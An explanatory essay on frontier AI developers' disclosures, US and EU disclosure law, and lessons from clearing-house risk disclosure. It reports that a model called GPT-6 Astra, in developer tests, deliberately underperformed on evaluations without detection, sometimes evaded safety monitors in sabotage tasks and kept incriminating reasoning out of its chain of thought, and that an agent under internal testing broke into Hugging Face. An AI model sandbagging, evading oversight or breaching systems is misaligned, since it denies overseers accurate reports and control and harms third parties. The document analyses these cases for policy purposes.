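# What frontier AI developers should disclose: safety rules, test results, prices and incidents

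## What frontier AI developers publish, and who relies on it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. These companies publish the safety rules they set for themselves, test results, price lists and, occasionally, accounts of incidents. Until January 2026, companies in the United States decided almost entirely for themselves what these documents contained. California now prescribes part of the contents, New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules.

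Few people outside a developer can test a frontier model before its release, so customers, investors, officials and bystanders rely largely on what the developer chooses or is required to tell them.

### One release and its documents

OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The oldest document that bears on the release is the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. It is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which capabilities it tests for, what results trigger which safeguards, and who decides. Such frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stated safeguards or decisions. OpenAI calls its top threshold "Critical", and Astra is the first model it has placed there for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with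 the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Readers can look for the evidence behind that classification in the system card, the report on evaluation results and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. (California law calls the version it requires a transparency report.) An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Astra's card opens with a safety overview of seven numbered points, which OpenAI also posted as a separate page. Most of the points report an improvement on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The overview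 gives only this ratio, so readers can't tell from it whether the flags fell from two in a hundred tasks or from two in ten thousand.

The fifth point, which is less comfortable for the company, is that Astra has more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, this is probably the most credible item on the page, because the company had a commercial reason to leave it out.

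OpenAI (2026) also updates the card after launch and keeps a change log on it. The September 22 entry covers updated alignment evaluations, and the September 29 entry records a new appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Anyone who built a product based on the launch-day card would need the log to learn that evidence had been added since.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, is aimed at customers and reports the company's own test results. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, 99% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. In *Path to Astra*, a post from before the launch, OpenAI said it had paused some frontier training for two weeks after a security incident in the summer. It also said it had held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until August 28 while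 it set stricter requirements for the training environment.

Finally, developers publish prices and access terms. A price list shows what a customer pays per unit of use, usually per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Access terms set out who can use the model, when, and in what form. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get GPT-6 Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The model most customers can buy therefore has fewer capabilities than the one that reached the Critical threshold, and customers have to read both the access terms and the system card to see this.

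### Customers and strangers

Developers write mostly for deployers, the businesses and public bodies that pay for a model and use it in their own products or work. Deployers of OpenAI's Astra had some room to protect themselves. Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI left the model switched off in enterprise workspaces until an administrator enabled it, so an insurer, for example, could read the system card before deciding whether to use it. The insurer could also decline, negotiate or buy from someone else.

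A third party, meaning anyone a model can harm who has no contract with its developer, has none of these options. Examples are a water utility whose control software contains a flaw that Astra could find, and a patient whose records sit on a badly defended server. No administrator can switch Astra off on their behalf. Customers, investors and third parties can all be risk-bearers, meaning those who suffer the loss if a risk comes true, but they differ greatly in what they can do with published information.

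In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-source AI. The incident led to OpenAI's training pause. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model. Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so Hugging Face could not have read one for this model, nor could it have been a customer. Disclosure that starts at release does not help those whom a model puts at risk before then.

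### Four kinds of information

Nearly everything in these documents is information of one of four kinds.

- Rules are what a developer commits itself to do: its thresholds, its safeguards and the people who take the decisions. The Preparedness Framework belongs here.
- Risk information is evidence about a particular model, chiefly evaluation results and the limits of its safeguards.
- Prices and terms include the price list, but also who may use which version, and on what conditions.
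- Incident data are facts about harm that has happened or nearly happened. For the gravest events, state laws use the category of the critical safety incident, which a frontier developer must report to a government office.

Regulators of clearing houses, the firms that guarantee payment to both sides of a financial trade, ask for disclosure along much the same lines.

A single document can contain several kinds of information. *Path to Astra* contains incident data (the pause and its cause) and rules (the stricter requirements for training). OpenAI's launch post is advertising, but the 100% score on a hacking test that it presents as a selling point is also risk information for anyone who runs a server. Sorting facts by document would hide this, because the developer decides which facts go into which document. It is more useful to ask who would act differently if they knew each fact.

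### From promises to law

Frontier AI developers' disclosures began with voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, told the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Nobody could enforce either promise, and each company decided for itself how much detail was enough to fulfill it.

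California's legislature tried to go much further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, state legislators then turned to transparency, partly in response to that fight, and three 2025 bills dropped the liability provisions and some of SB 1047's other contested parts. One of these was California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. This history may explain why the laws contain many requirements about what a developer must publish and comparatively few about how safe its model must be.

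The idea has since spread. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as laws in California, New York and Illinois.

| Law | Who is covered | From when |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above 500 million dollars in yearly revenue | January 2026 |
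| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, in a statute closely related to California's | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, in a statute closely related to California's | January 2027; most duties from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Any company that places such a model on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 for new models; August 2027 for models already on the market |

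An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the thresholds count every operation used in training. Legislators use this measure because a developer knows the number before anyone has tested the model. But it is a crude proxy for danger, and the European threshold is ten times lower than the Californian one. California's revenue test is flawed for a different reason. It leaves out companies that have raised billions from investors but sold little so far, even though low sales don't make a model less dangerous.

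### The federal position in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. For a frontier developer the binding American duties to disclose are therefore those of the states, and for two years the argument in Washington has been about whether Congress or the president should override them. (Lawyers call this preemption.)

No attempt to override state AI laws has yet become a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces these attempts. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off certain broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House published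 a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

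None of this has displaced the frontier laws in the table, but the administration has had more success against bills that had not yet passed. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, using the same two thresholds as California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, after the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed".

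The main proposal in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It combined audits of the largest developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 and which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

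The FRONTIER Act would require every developer above 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new model, and the larger ones to publish a safety framework too. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a "large" developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would face only the lighter duties in California, but would count as large under the federal bill. The federal test is better for a law meant to protect third parties, because spending is a better indicator than sales of what a company can build.

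The contested part of the bill is its ninth section, which, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the section's targets. The section would leave in place general laws, rules for deployers, protections for minors and state procurement rules.

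On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill, with the full text still to follow, according to her statement on Targeted News Service. The new version would set a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' (2026) summary of a Politico report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. It remains unclear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", which matters when one law requires faster reports and another requires fuller ones.

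Industry argues that leaving regulation to the states raises costs, especially for small firms, because the rules conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, made this argument at a panel on December 1. His example was online safety laws, some of which require age checks while restricting the data those checks need. Frontier disclosure is a weaker example, because small firms mostly fall below the thresholds and the three state laws are similar enough that a developer could probably write one framework for all three. The argument is stronger for future laws, since nothing requires other states to copy California.

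The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. Lau and colleagues put them at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a veto, so a new federal law still needs Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, also with a federal floor. He wants the present Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. On the December panel, Schruers expected some federal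 movement, though perhaps nothing comprehensive. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months, and Alan Butler of EPIC did not expect a president to sign one in that time. Fiefia plans to bring his own bill back in Utah's next session.

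## How clearing houses disclose their rules and risks

Clearing houses have worked under an international disclosure standard since 2012, while legislators in Washington are arguing over who should write disclosure rules for AI developers. The two businesses are very different, but they raise a similar problem. A clearing house's safety depends on a risk model that outsiders can't easily inspect, and other people lose money if the model is wrong.

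### What a clearing house does

Suppose a utility agrees to buy next year's electricity from a trader at €40 per megawatt-hour. Each side now depends on the other to honour the contract. A clearing house, also called a central counterparty or CCP, removes this dependence by replacing the contract with two new ones. It buys the electricity from the trader at €40 and sells it to the utility at the same price. If the trader goes bankrupt, the utility's contract with the clearing house still stands.

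The clearing house's purchases and sales always match, so it neither gains nor loses when prices move. It loses money only if a clearing member fails to pay. Clearing members are the firms, and occasionally individuals, that trade directly through the clearing house; everyone else trades as a member's client.

To protect itself, the clearing house collects two kinds of margin. Variation margin settles gains and losses in cash, usually every day. If the price falls to €38, the utility pays €2 per megawatt-hour, which the clearing house passes to the trader. Initial margin is collateral that members hand over in advance to cover the loss that could build up between a member's last payment and the clearing house's disposal of that member's contracts. Finanstilsynet's *Nasdaq Clearing AB* (2018), a notice from Norway's financial regulator, explains that margin mainly reflects the risk of a member's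 entire portfolio, so a gain on one contract can offset a loss on another.

A statistical model sets initial margin, largely from past price movements. The margin covers most price movements but not all, because covering every conceivable one would make trading too expensive. Losses beyond the margin fall to a default fund that all members pay into. If one member fails and its own collateral runs out, the clearing house draws on the other members' contributions. Each member can therefore lose money if the clearing house manages other members' risk badly, so it has a strong motive to read what the clearing house discloses.

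### The default at Nasdaq Clearing

In September 2018 Einar Aas, a private trader, defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house where he was a clearing member in his own right. He held a large position that lost money when the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices widened. On September 10 the gap widened by €5.56 in a day. According to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), the largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the margin model covered changes of up to about €4.

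Nasdaq Clearing called for more margin that day and Aas did not pay in full. At 8.20 the next morning the clearing house declared him in default. It then invited four of the market's 166 members to bid for his portfolio in a closed auction, which it preferred to selling in an already volatile market. Nasdaq reported the losses in a statement carried by Mondo Visione and said that the auction closed all the positions within 48 hours.

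Clearing houses call the order in which they use the available money the default waterfall. At Nasdaq Clearing it worked as follows.

| Order | Whose money | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aas's margin | All of it |
| 2 | Aas's contribution to the default fund | All of it |
| 3 | Nasdaq Clearing's own capital | €7 million |
| 4 | The other members' contributions to the default fund | €107 million |

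The other members thus bore about 94% of the loss that Aas's own money did not cover. Quartz's *On the anniversary of Lehman's collapse, a stunning trader default in Norway* put the members' fund at €166 million before the default, so this one default used up almost two thirds of it. Aas's portfolio had accounted for less than 5% of the initial margin in Nasdaq's commodity clearing service, so a member who judged each portfolio's danger by its share of the margin would have badly underestimated the danger of his.

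The members also had to refill the fund quickly. Nasdaq Clearing sent the notices on Thursday, September 13, and wanted the money by Monday. According to Sweetcrude Reports, Fortum, a Finnish energy company, had to contribute about €20 million and Norway's Statkraft €5 million. Nasdaq Clearing added SEK 200 million (about €19 million) of its own for 90 days, which would be lost first if another member failed. The members eventually got some of their money back. Nasdaq, the parent company, recorded a $23 million charge in the last quarter of 2018 for a programme to return capital to them, on top of anything it might recover from Aas.

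Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, later found serious deficiencies at the clearing house, including margin calls that were too low. Its *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine* records a fine of SEK 300 million, which an appeal court cut to SEK 250 million. The regulator had found a configuration error in the margin calculations, but Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had neither evaluated nor established a causal link between the error and the 2018 losses. Members could hardly have discovered such an error by reading a description of how the model was supposed to work.

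Nasdaq Clearing addressed its question-and-answer document on the default to members only and warned that it might be incomplete. The document is informative about the price movement and the auction, but it doesn't give the size of the loss, which Nasdaq disclosed in a separate statement.

### Principle 23

*Principles for financial market infrastructures* sets the international standard for what clearing houses should disclose before anything goes wrong. It was published in April 2012 by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) and a committee of central banks, then called CPSS and renamed CPMI in 2014. The standard also applies to payment systems and other institutions on which markets depend. Under Principle 23, a clearing house should have clear and comprehensive rules and tell its members enough for them to understand the risks, fees and other material costs of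 taking part.

CPSS-IOSCO's *Disclosure framework for financial market infrastructures* (2012), a consultation draft, reproduces the five "key considerations" that make up the detail of the principle:

1. Members should receive the rules and procedures in full, and the public should receive the relevant rules and key procedures.
2. The clearing house should describe how its system works, and what rights and obligations it and its members have, clearly enough for members to assess their risks.
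3. It should provide the documents and training that members need to understand the rules and the risks.
4. It should publish its fee for each individual service and its policy on discounts, and describe the services so that users can compare prices.
5. It should regularly complete and publish a standard disclosure framework, along with at least basic data on the volume and value of transactions.

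The third consideration goes well beyond publication. The Australian version, in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties Standard 20*, gives members the main responsibility for understanding the risks. But a clearing house that sees a member acting as if it doesn't understand them should step in, and should tell the central bank if the member poses a significant risk.

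National regulators turn the principles into binding rules. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand has put the whole list, including fees, into secondary legislation. Australia's standard leaves out fees but is stricter elsewhere, requiring clearing houses to disclose how much discretion they have over key decisions in a crisis. This matters because a rule that management can suspend protects members less than it seems to. Under the Australian guidance, each member should see the stress-test scenarios and its own results, while plans for keeping the business running in an emergency typically go to members but not to the public.

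### Written answers on a common template

A clearing house could satisfy the first key consideration by posting several hundred pages of rules. The disclosure framework is meant to make this material readable. Every institution follows the same template, which starts with the date on which the information was accurate, followed by an executive summary, a general description with key figures, and a summary of major changes since the last edition. In the longest part, the institution explains in its own words how it meets each principle.

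The draft's instructions allow an institution to point readers to its rules but not simply to quote them as an answer. The ban is sensible. If a rulebook states that the clearing house "may require additional margin at its discretion", a member still needs to know when the clearing house normally does this, who decides, and how much notice it gives.

The draft also calls for an update after any material change and a full review at least every two years, though the Australian central bank wants a review every year. CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012) announced the final version that December. This version more closely follows the method used by outside assessors, chiefly the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, so an assessor can compare its own findings with a clearing house's answers point by point.

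### Numbers every quarter

In February 2015 the two bodies added a list of figures for every clearing house to publish, because a text that changes every year or two can't show whether a clearing house had enough money last quarter. CPMI-IOSCO's *Public quantitative disclosure standards for central counterparties* (2026), the latest edition, is a draft for consultation.

Under the list, clearing houses must update most figures quarterly, some financial accounts annually, and margin rates on individual contracts whenever they change. They should publish the quarterly figures within one to two months. All clearing houses should use a common template and post it on their websites, where earlier editions stay available. If a figure is irrelevant or missing, the clearing house explains why.

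Many of the disclosures pair a promise or an estimate with the actual result. A clearing house reports its target for keeping its core systems running and the figure it achieved over the past twelve months. It also estimates how much it would lose in extreme but plausible conditions if its largest member failed, and if its largest two failed. It reports how many days in the quarter the estimated loss exceeded the money set aside, and by how much. Some clearing houses need enough money to survive only one such failure, but CPMI-IOSCO want both estimates from all of them so that readers can compare clearing houses.

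The standard is softer on defaults, where clearing houses are only "encouraged" to publish the loss, the margin that was available and the other money used, as soon as practicable and subject to legal constraints. This is a weakness, because members most want figures when a default happens, which is also when a clearing house has most reason to delay them.

The burden on clearing houses is probably modest. CPMI-IOSCO tried to choose data that most of them already collected, and clearing houses had indicated that a single standard format might be less work than answering many separate requests.

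### One measure worked through

The most useful item for judging a margin model is its back-test, a comparison of the margin a clearing house held with the losses it was actually exposed to. Take a clearing house with 80 member accounts. Each day it checks whether the margin in each account would have covered that account's exposure. Over 250 trading days this gives 80 × 250 = 20,000 observations. If margin fell short 120 times, the coverage level is

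(20,000 − 120) ÷ 20,000 = 99.4%.

A clearing house that aims for 99% would have met its target, but the percentage doesn't reflect the size of the shortfalls. If each of the 120 shortfalls was €10,000, they totaled €1.2 million, and the default fund could easily have absorbed any of them. If 119 were €10,000 and one was €100 million, coverage would still be 99.4%, but the largest could have emptied the fund. Clearing houses must therefore also publish the average and the largest shortfall. Aas's account on September 10 would have counted as one shortfall, and it cost other people €114 million.

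Even the average and the maximum don't show when the shortfalls happened, and the back-test item does not require dates. The 120 shortfalls could be spread over the year, or 80 could fall on one day and 40 on the next. The second pattern is far more dangerous, because several members might fail together. FX Markets' *Nasdaq default came at time of mass margin breaches* used public disclosures to show that many members had suffered margin shortfalls around the time of Aas's default in 2018.

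The denominator can also make coverage misleading. If the same clearing house opened another 80 accounts that hardly traded, it would have 40,000 observations and still 120 shortfalls, so coverage would rise to 99.7% with no change in the risk. Readers can at least detect this, because the standard requires clearing houses to disclose both counts as well as the percentage.

### The dispute over margin data

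In March 2020, when Covid-19 hit financial markets, clearing houses demanded large amounts of extra margin, and regulators began to examine whether these demands had been unexpectedly large. In January 2025 the regulators published ten proposals on margin, eight of them for clearing houses. CPMI-IOSCO (2026) proposed changes to the disclosure standards and related guidance on May 6, 2026, to carry out those eight.

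Clearing houses would have to disclose the initial margin from their core model separately from "add-ons", the extra amounts they charge for particular risks such as a very concentrated portfolio. They would publish back-tests for their most relevant products as well as for each service as a whole. They would also split variation margin by service and currency.

The most contested addition is a measure of how sharply margin can rise. For each of its most relevant products, a clearing house would report the largest percentage increase in initial margin within one business day, and within 20 business days, over the past three months and the past year. If margin on a contract rose from €4 to €5 overnight and to €7 within 20 business days, the one-day figure would be 25% and the 20-day figure 75%. The clearing house would put the largest increase in the product's price volatility at around the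 same time beside each figure, so that readers could see whether margin had risen faster than the risk it was meant to cover.

FIA (2026), a response from the futures industry's trade association, welcomed the proposals but sought further disclosure. It wanted clearing houses to provide simulators that let both members and clients calculate their margin in advance, including all material add-ons. It also wanted clearer accounts of when clearing houses override their models, how they size the default fund and which stress scenarios they use. A firm that can't predict a margin call has to keep cash idle or risk running short when the call comes.

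CCP Global, which represents 45 members operating more than 60 clearing houses, objected to much of the new data. Its main complaint, in *CPMI-IOSCO consultation on updated guidance and public disclosures to implement initial margin* (2026), is that figures for single products could give a false picture of how well the margin model works, because large clearing houses set margin on whole portfolios. A member that has bought one electricity contract and sold a similar one needs less margin than the two contracts would need separately, and single-product figures leave out this offset. "Most relevant product" also means something different at each clearing house, so the new figures might make comparison harder. Some of CCP Global's members urged CPMI-IOSCO to drop the new measure of margin increases, which they called untested. They argued that after a calm year it could lead firms to underestimate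 how much cash they would need in a crisis.

The point about portfolios is a good one, but it is a reason to find a better measure, not to have none. FIA suggested testing margin models against an agreed set of past market crises, which would deal with the problem of calm years. The 2012 draft of the disclosure framework suggested that each clearing house report the margin it would charge on the same simple example portfolios, which could deal with the portfolio problem. The 2026 list has no such item. Running agreed portfolios through agreed crises would combine the two ideas, and users would probably learn more from the results than from the largest increase that happened to occur last year.

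CCP Global is less convincing when it argues that clearing houses already give each member a detailed breakdown of its own margin. This helps members, but clients, prospective members and the public don't receive it. CCP Global itself points out that clearing houses generally have no direct relationship with clients. It says clearing members should explain margin to their clients, as the two remaining proposals of January 2025 would have them do, and complains that the regulators are moving ahead without those proposals. The complaint about the order of work is fair, but it doesn't show that the public figures are unnecessary.

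Comments were due by June 30, 2026. CPMI-IOSCO would encourage clearing houses to adopt the changes within twelve months of a final report.

### Using and comparing the figures

The FX Markets article shows that reporters without access to Nasdaq Clearing's internal data could use the figures to place one trader's failure in a wider pattern of margin shortfalls. They could do so only afterwards, because figures for the quarter that ended in September 2018 would have been due in October or November, one to two months later. Quarterly disclosure helps people judge a clearing house and decide whether to keep using it, but it is too slow to warn them of a particular default.

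CPMI-IOSCO don't claim that the figures are enough for a firm to decide whether to trust a clearing house, and they accept that members may legitimately ask for more. They also warn that comparing clearing houses by their estimated losses from one or two failures is incomplete, because clearing houses serve markets of different sizes and a few members may dominate some of those markets. Some clearing houses run back-tests once a day and others continuously, so the same coverage level can mean different degrees of protection. The figures are more reliable for tracking one clearing house over time, provided it discloses changes in its methods. The standard requires clearing houses to list and date every change to their main model settings during the quarter.

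### What could carry over to AI

CPMI and IOSCO wrote these standards for financial firms, so applying them to AI developers is an analogy. Five features of the design look worth copying, some with changes.

Fixed measures would prevent a developer from choosing the most flattering way to present a result after seeing it. OpenAI gave only a ratio for GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour flags. Under a rule like the one for back-tests, it would also have had to publish the number of flags and tasks for each model, and some measure of how serious the worst case was. But fixed measures are harder to maintain in AI than in clearing. A margin model can be checked against new market prices every day, whereas an AI test stops being informative once models score close to 100%. A standard for developers would need a procedure for replacing such tests, preferably with a period in which developers report results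 from both the old test and the new one.

Clearing houses also report on fixed dates, whether or not the quarter went well. AI developers publish system cards only when they release a model, so a system card could not have served as a warning to Hugging Face about an unreleased one. If developers published quarterly reports that included models in internal use, outsiders would at least learn what those models could do, but developers would still need to send urgent warnings separately.

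Keeping old reports online lets readers compare disclosures over time. Most of the points in Astra's safety overview compare it only with the previous model. Small changes can add up over several generations, but readers would see this only if developers reported the same measures each time and noted any changes in method. The change log on Astra's system card helps, but it covers only one model.

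The rule on explaining omissions may be the easiest to adopt. If a developer stops running a test, the result usually disappears from the next system card, and only someone who compares the two cards will notice. On a common template, the row would remain, with a reason in place of the number. Clearing houses that want to leave out a figure because it would expose a member's confidential business must also explain this to their supervisor, and CPMI-IOSCO expect such exclusions to be exceptional and, where possible, temporary.

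CPMI-IOSCO expect clearing houses to publish these figures to everyone, including people who have no contract with the clearing house or its members. A water utility that has never bought anything from OpenAI would need the same access to learn about the risks that OpenAI's models pose to it.

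## Why disclosure works differently when third parties bear the risk

Access alone would not help the utility much, because it has bought nothing and so cannot switch to another seller. The economic case for leaving disclosure to companies depends on buyers reading what sellers publish, comparing it and buying elsewhere.

### The case for leaving it to sellers

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, explained why sellers might reveal the quality of their products even if no law made them. The seller of the best product has an obvious reason to prove its quality. Once it has done so, buyers conclude that the silent sellers are worse on average than they had thought, which gives the next best seller a reason to speak up, and so on down the line. Economists call this unravelling. It depends on five premises:

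1. The seller knows how good its product is.
2. The seller can prove this at little cost. It may stay silent, but it can't get away with lying.
3. Buyers know that the seller has the information, so they treat silence as bad news.
4. Buyers care about quality because they suffer when it is poor.
5. Buyers can respond by paying less or going elsewhere.

Suppose four developers each sell an AI model worth $100 to a customer before any losses. The models differ only in expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The expected loss per customer is $0 for developer A, $10 for B, $20 for C and $30 for D. A developer can prove its figure for $2 per customer. Customers know the four figures but not which developer each belongs to.

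In a market where customers bear every loss and no developer has disclosed anything, customers pay $85 for any of the four models because the average expected loss is $15. If A proves that its model causes no losses, it can charge $100 and be $13 better off after the cost of disclosure. Customers then know that the other three models have an average expected loss of $20 and will pay only $80 for each, so B has a reason to disclose, and then C. D gains nothing by disclosing, because customers can identify it by elimination.

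| Developer | Expected loss | Price if it stays silent | Price if it discloses | Gain after the $2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $85 | $100 | $13 |
| B | $10 | $80 | $90 | $8 |
| C | $20 | $75 | $80 | $3 |
| D | $30 | $70 | $70 | −$2 |

If customers bear only a tenth of each loss and strangers bear the rest, customers lose $0, $1, $2 and $3 on the four models, or $1.50 on average. Every developer can therefore charge $98.50 without disclosing anything. A could raise its price by at most $1.50 by proving that its model is harmless, which is less than the $2 the proof would cost. The others would gain even less, so nobody discloses. Strangers lose an average of $13.50 for every customer served, and none of the prices reflect that loss.

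Between these two cases, developers stop disclosing one at a time as outsiders bear more of the harm, starting with the most dangerous. If customers bear a share *s* of the losses, A discloses when 15*s* is more than $2, B when 10*s* is, and C when 5*s* is. C therefore stops disclosing once customers' share drops below 40%, B below 20% and A below about 13%.

The result depends on how much disclosure costs per customer. For a developer with millions of customers, testing and publishing might cost only ten cents each, and then A, B and C would disclose even if customers bore only a tenth of the losses. But some costs of disclosure grow with the business, such as the cost of lawsuits that a frank account of a model's dangers might invite.

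Requiring all four developers to disclose would not solve the whole problem either. D's model causes $30 more harm than A's, but customers who bear a tenth of the losses would pay only $3 more for A's. If A's safeguards cost $5 per customer, A would lose business to D even if customers knew all the facts. Disclosure protects third parties only if it also reaches someone who has a reason to care about the other $27 of harm and the power to reduce it.

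### Where the premises fail

Third parties don't buy the model, so they can't withhold payment or switch suppliers. They may not know that they are exposed to its risks, and people who have never heard of a model won't infer anything from a test result missing from its system card. Even if they read the card, few could judge what a score on a hacking test meant for them.

Some premises of the case for disclosure are doubtful even when customers bear the risk, because a developer can't disclose an expected loss it hasn't estimated. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict.

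Customers also have limited ability to switch developers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little. They argued that regulators would therefore need to ensure quality and disclosure, since competition might not. Several developers still compete at the frontier, so customers retain some ability to switch.

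### Important to whom?

A fact is material when it is important enough that a company should disclose it. How much a developer has to disclose depends heavily on whose decisions or losses count in judging what is material.

A fact is material to a customer if it would change whether they buy the model, what they pay or how they use it. How often a model misreads long documents would be material to a law firm, for example.

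A fact matters to investors if it bears on the value of their shares. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it determines that the incident is material to investors, as the broadcaster CNA explains. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's own finances and operations. Outsiders therefore benefit from this short deadline only if the company decides that the incident matters to its investors.

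Based on the figures alone, the larger a developer grows, the more damage it can do to other people before its investors need to hear about it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If an AI agent caused $50 million of damage at a group of hospitals, and Anthropic paid for all of it, the payment would be about 0.3% of that quarter's revenue. Investors might still want to know, because an incident like this could frighten customers or bring new regulation.

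A fact is material to people who may be harmed if it bears on a serious loss they could suffer, regardless of what that loss would cost the developer. This is the right test for third parties, but a law that uses it needs a cut-off, because almost any capability could hurt someone, and a developer that reported every possibility would bury the important ones.

California put its cut-off in the definition of "catastrophic risk", and SB 53's duties to publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments are built around that term. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

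- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

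Under a separate section, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. The statute defines property as "tangible or intangible", and shares are intangible, so without the exclusion it might have covered an escaped model that injured nobody but cut its developer's market value by a billion dollars. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the exclusion among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, so legislators may not have intended it as a principle. It nevertheless separates public danger from shareholders' losses, which the SEC's test does not do.

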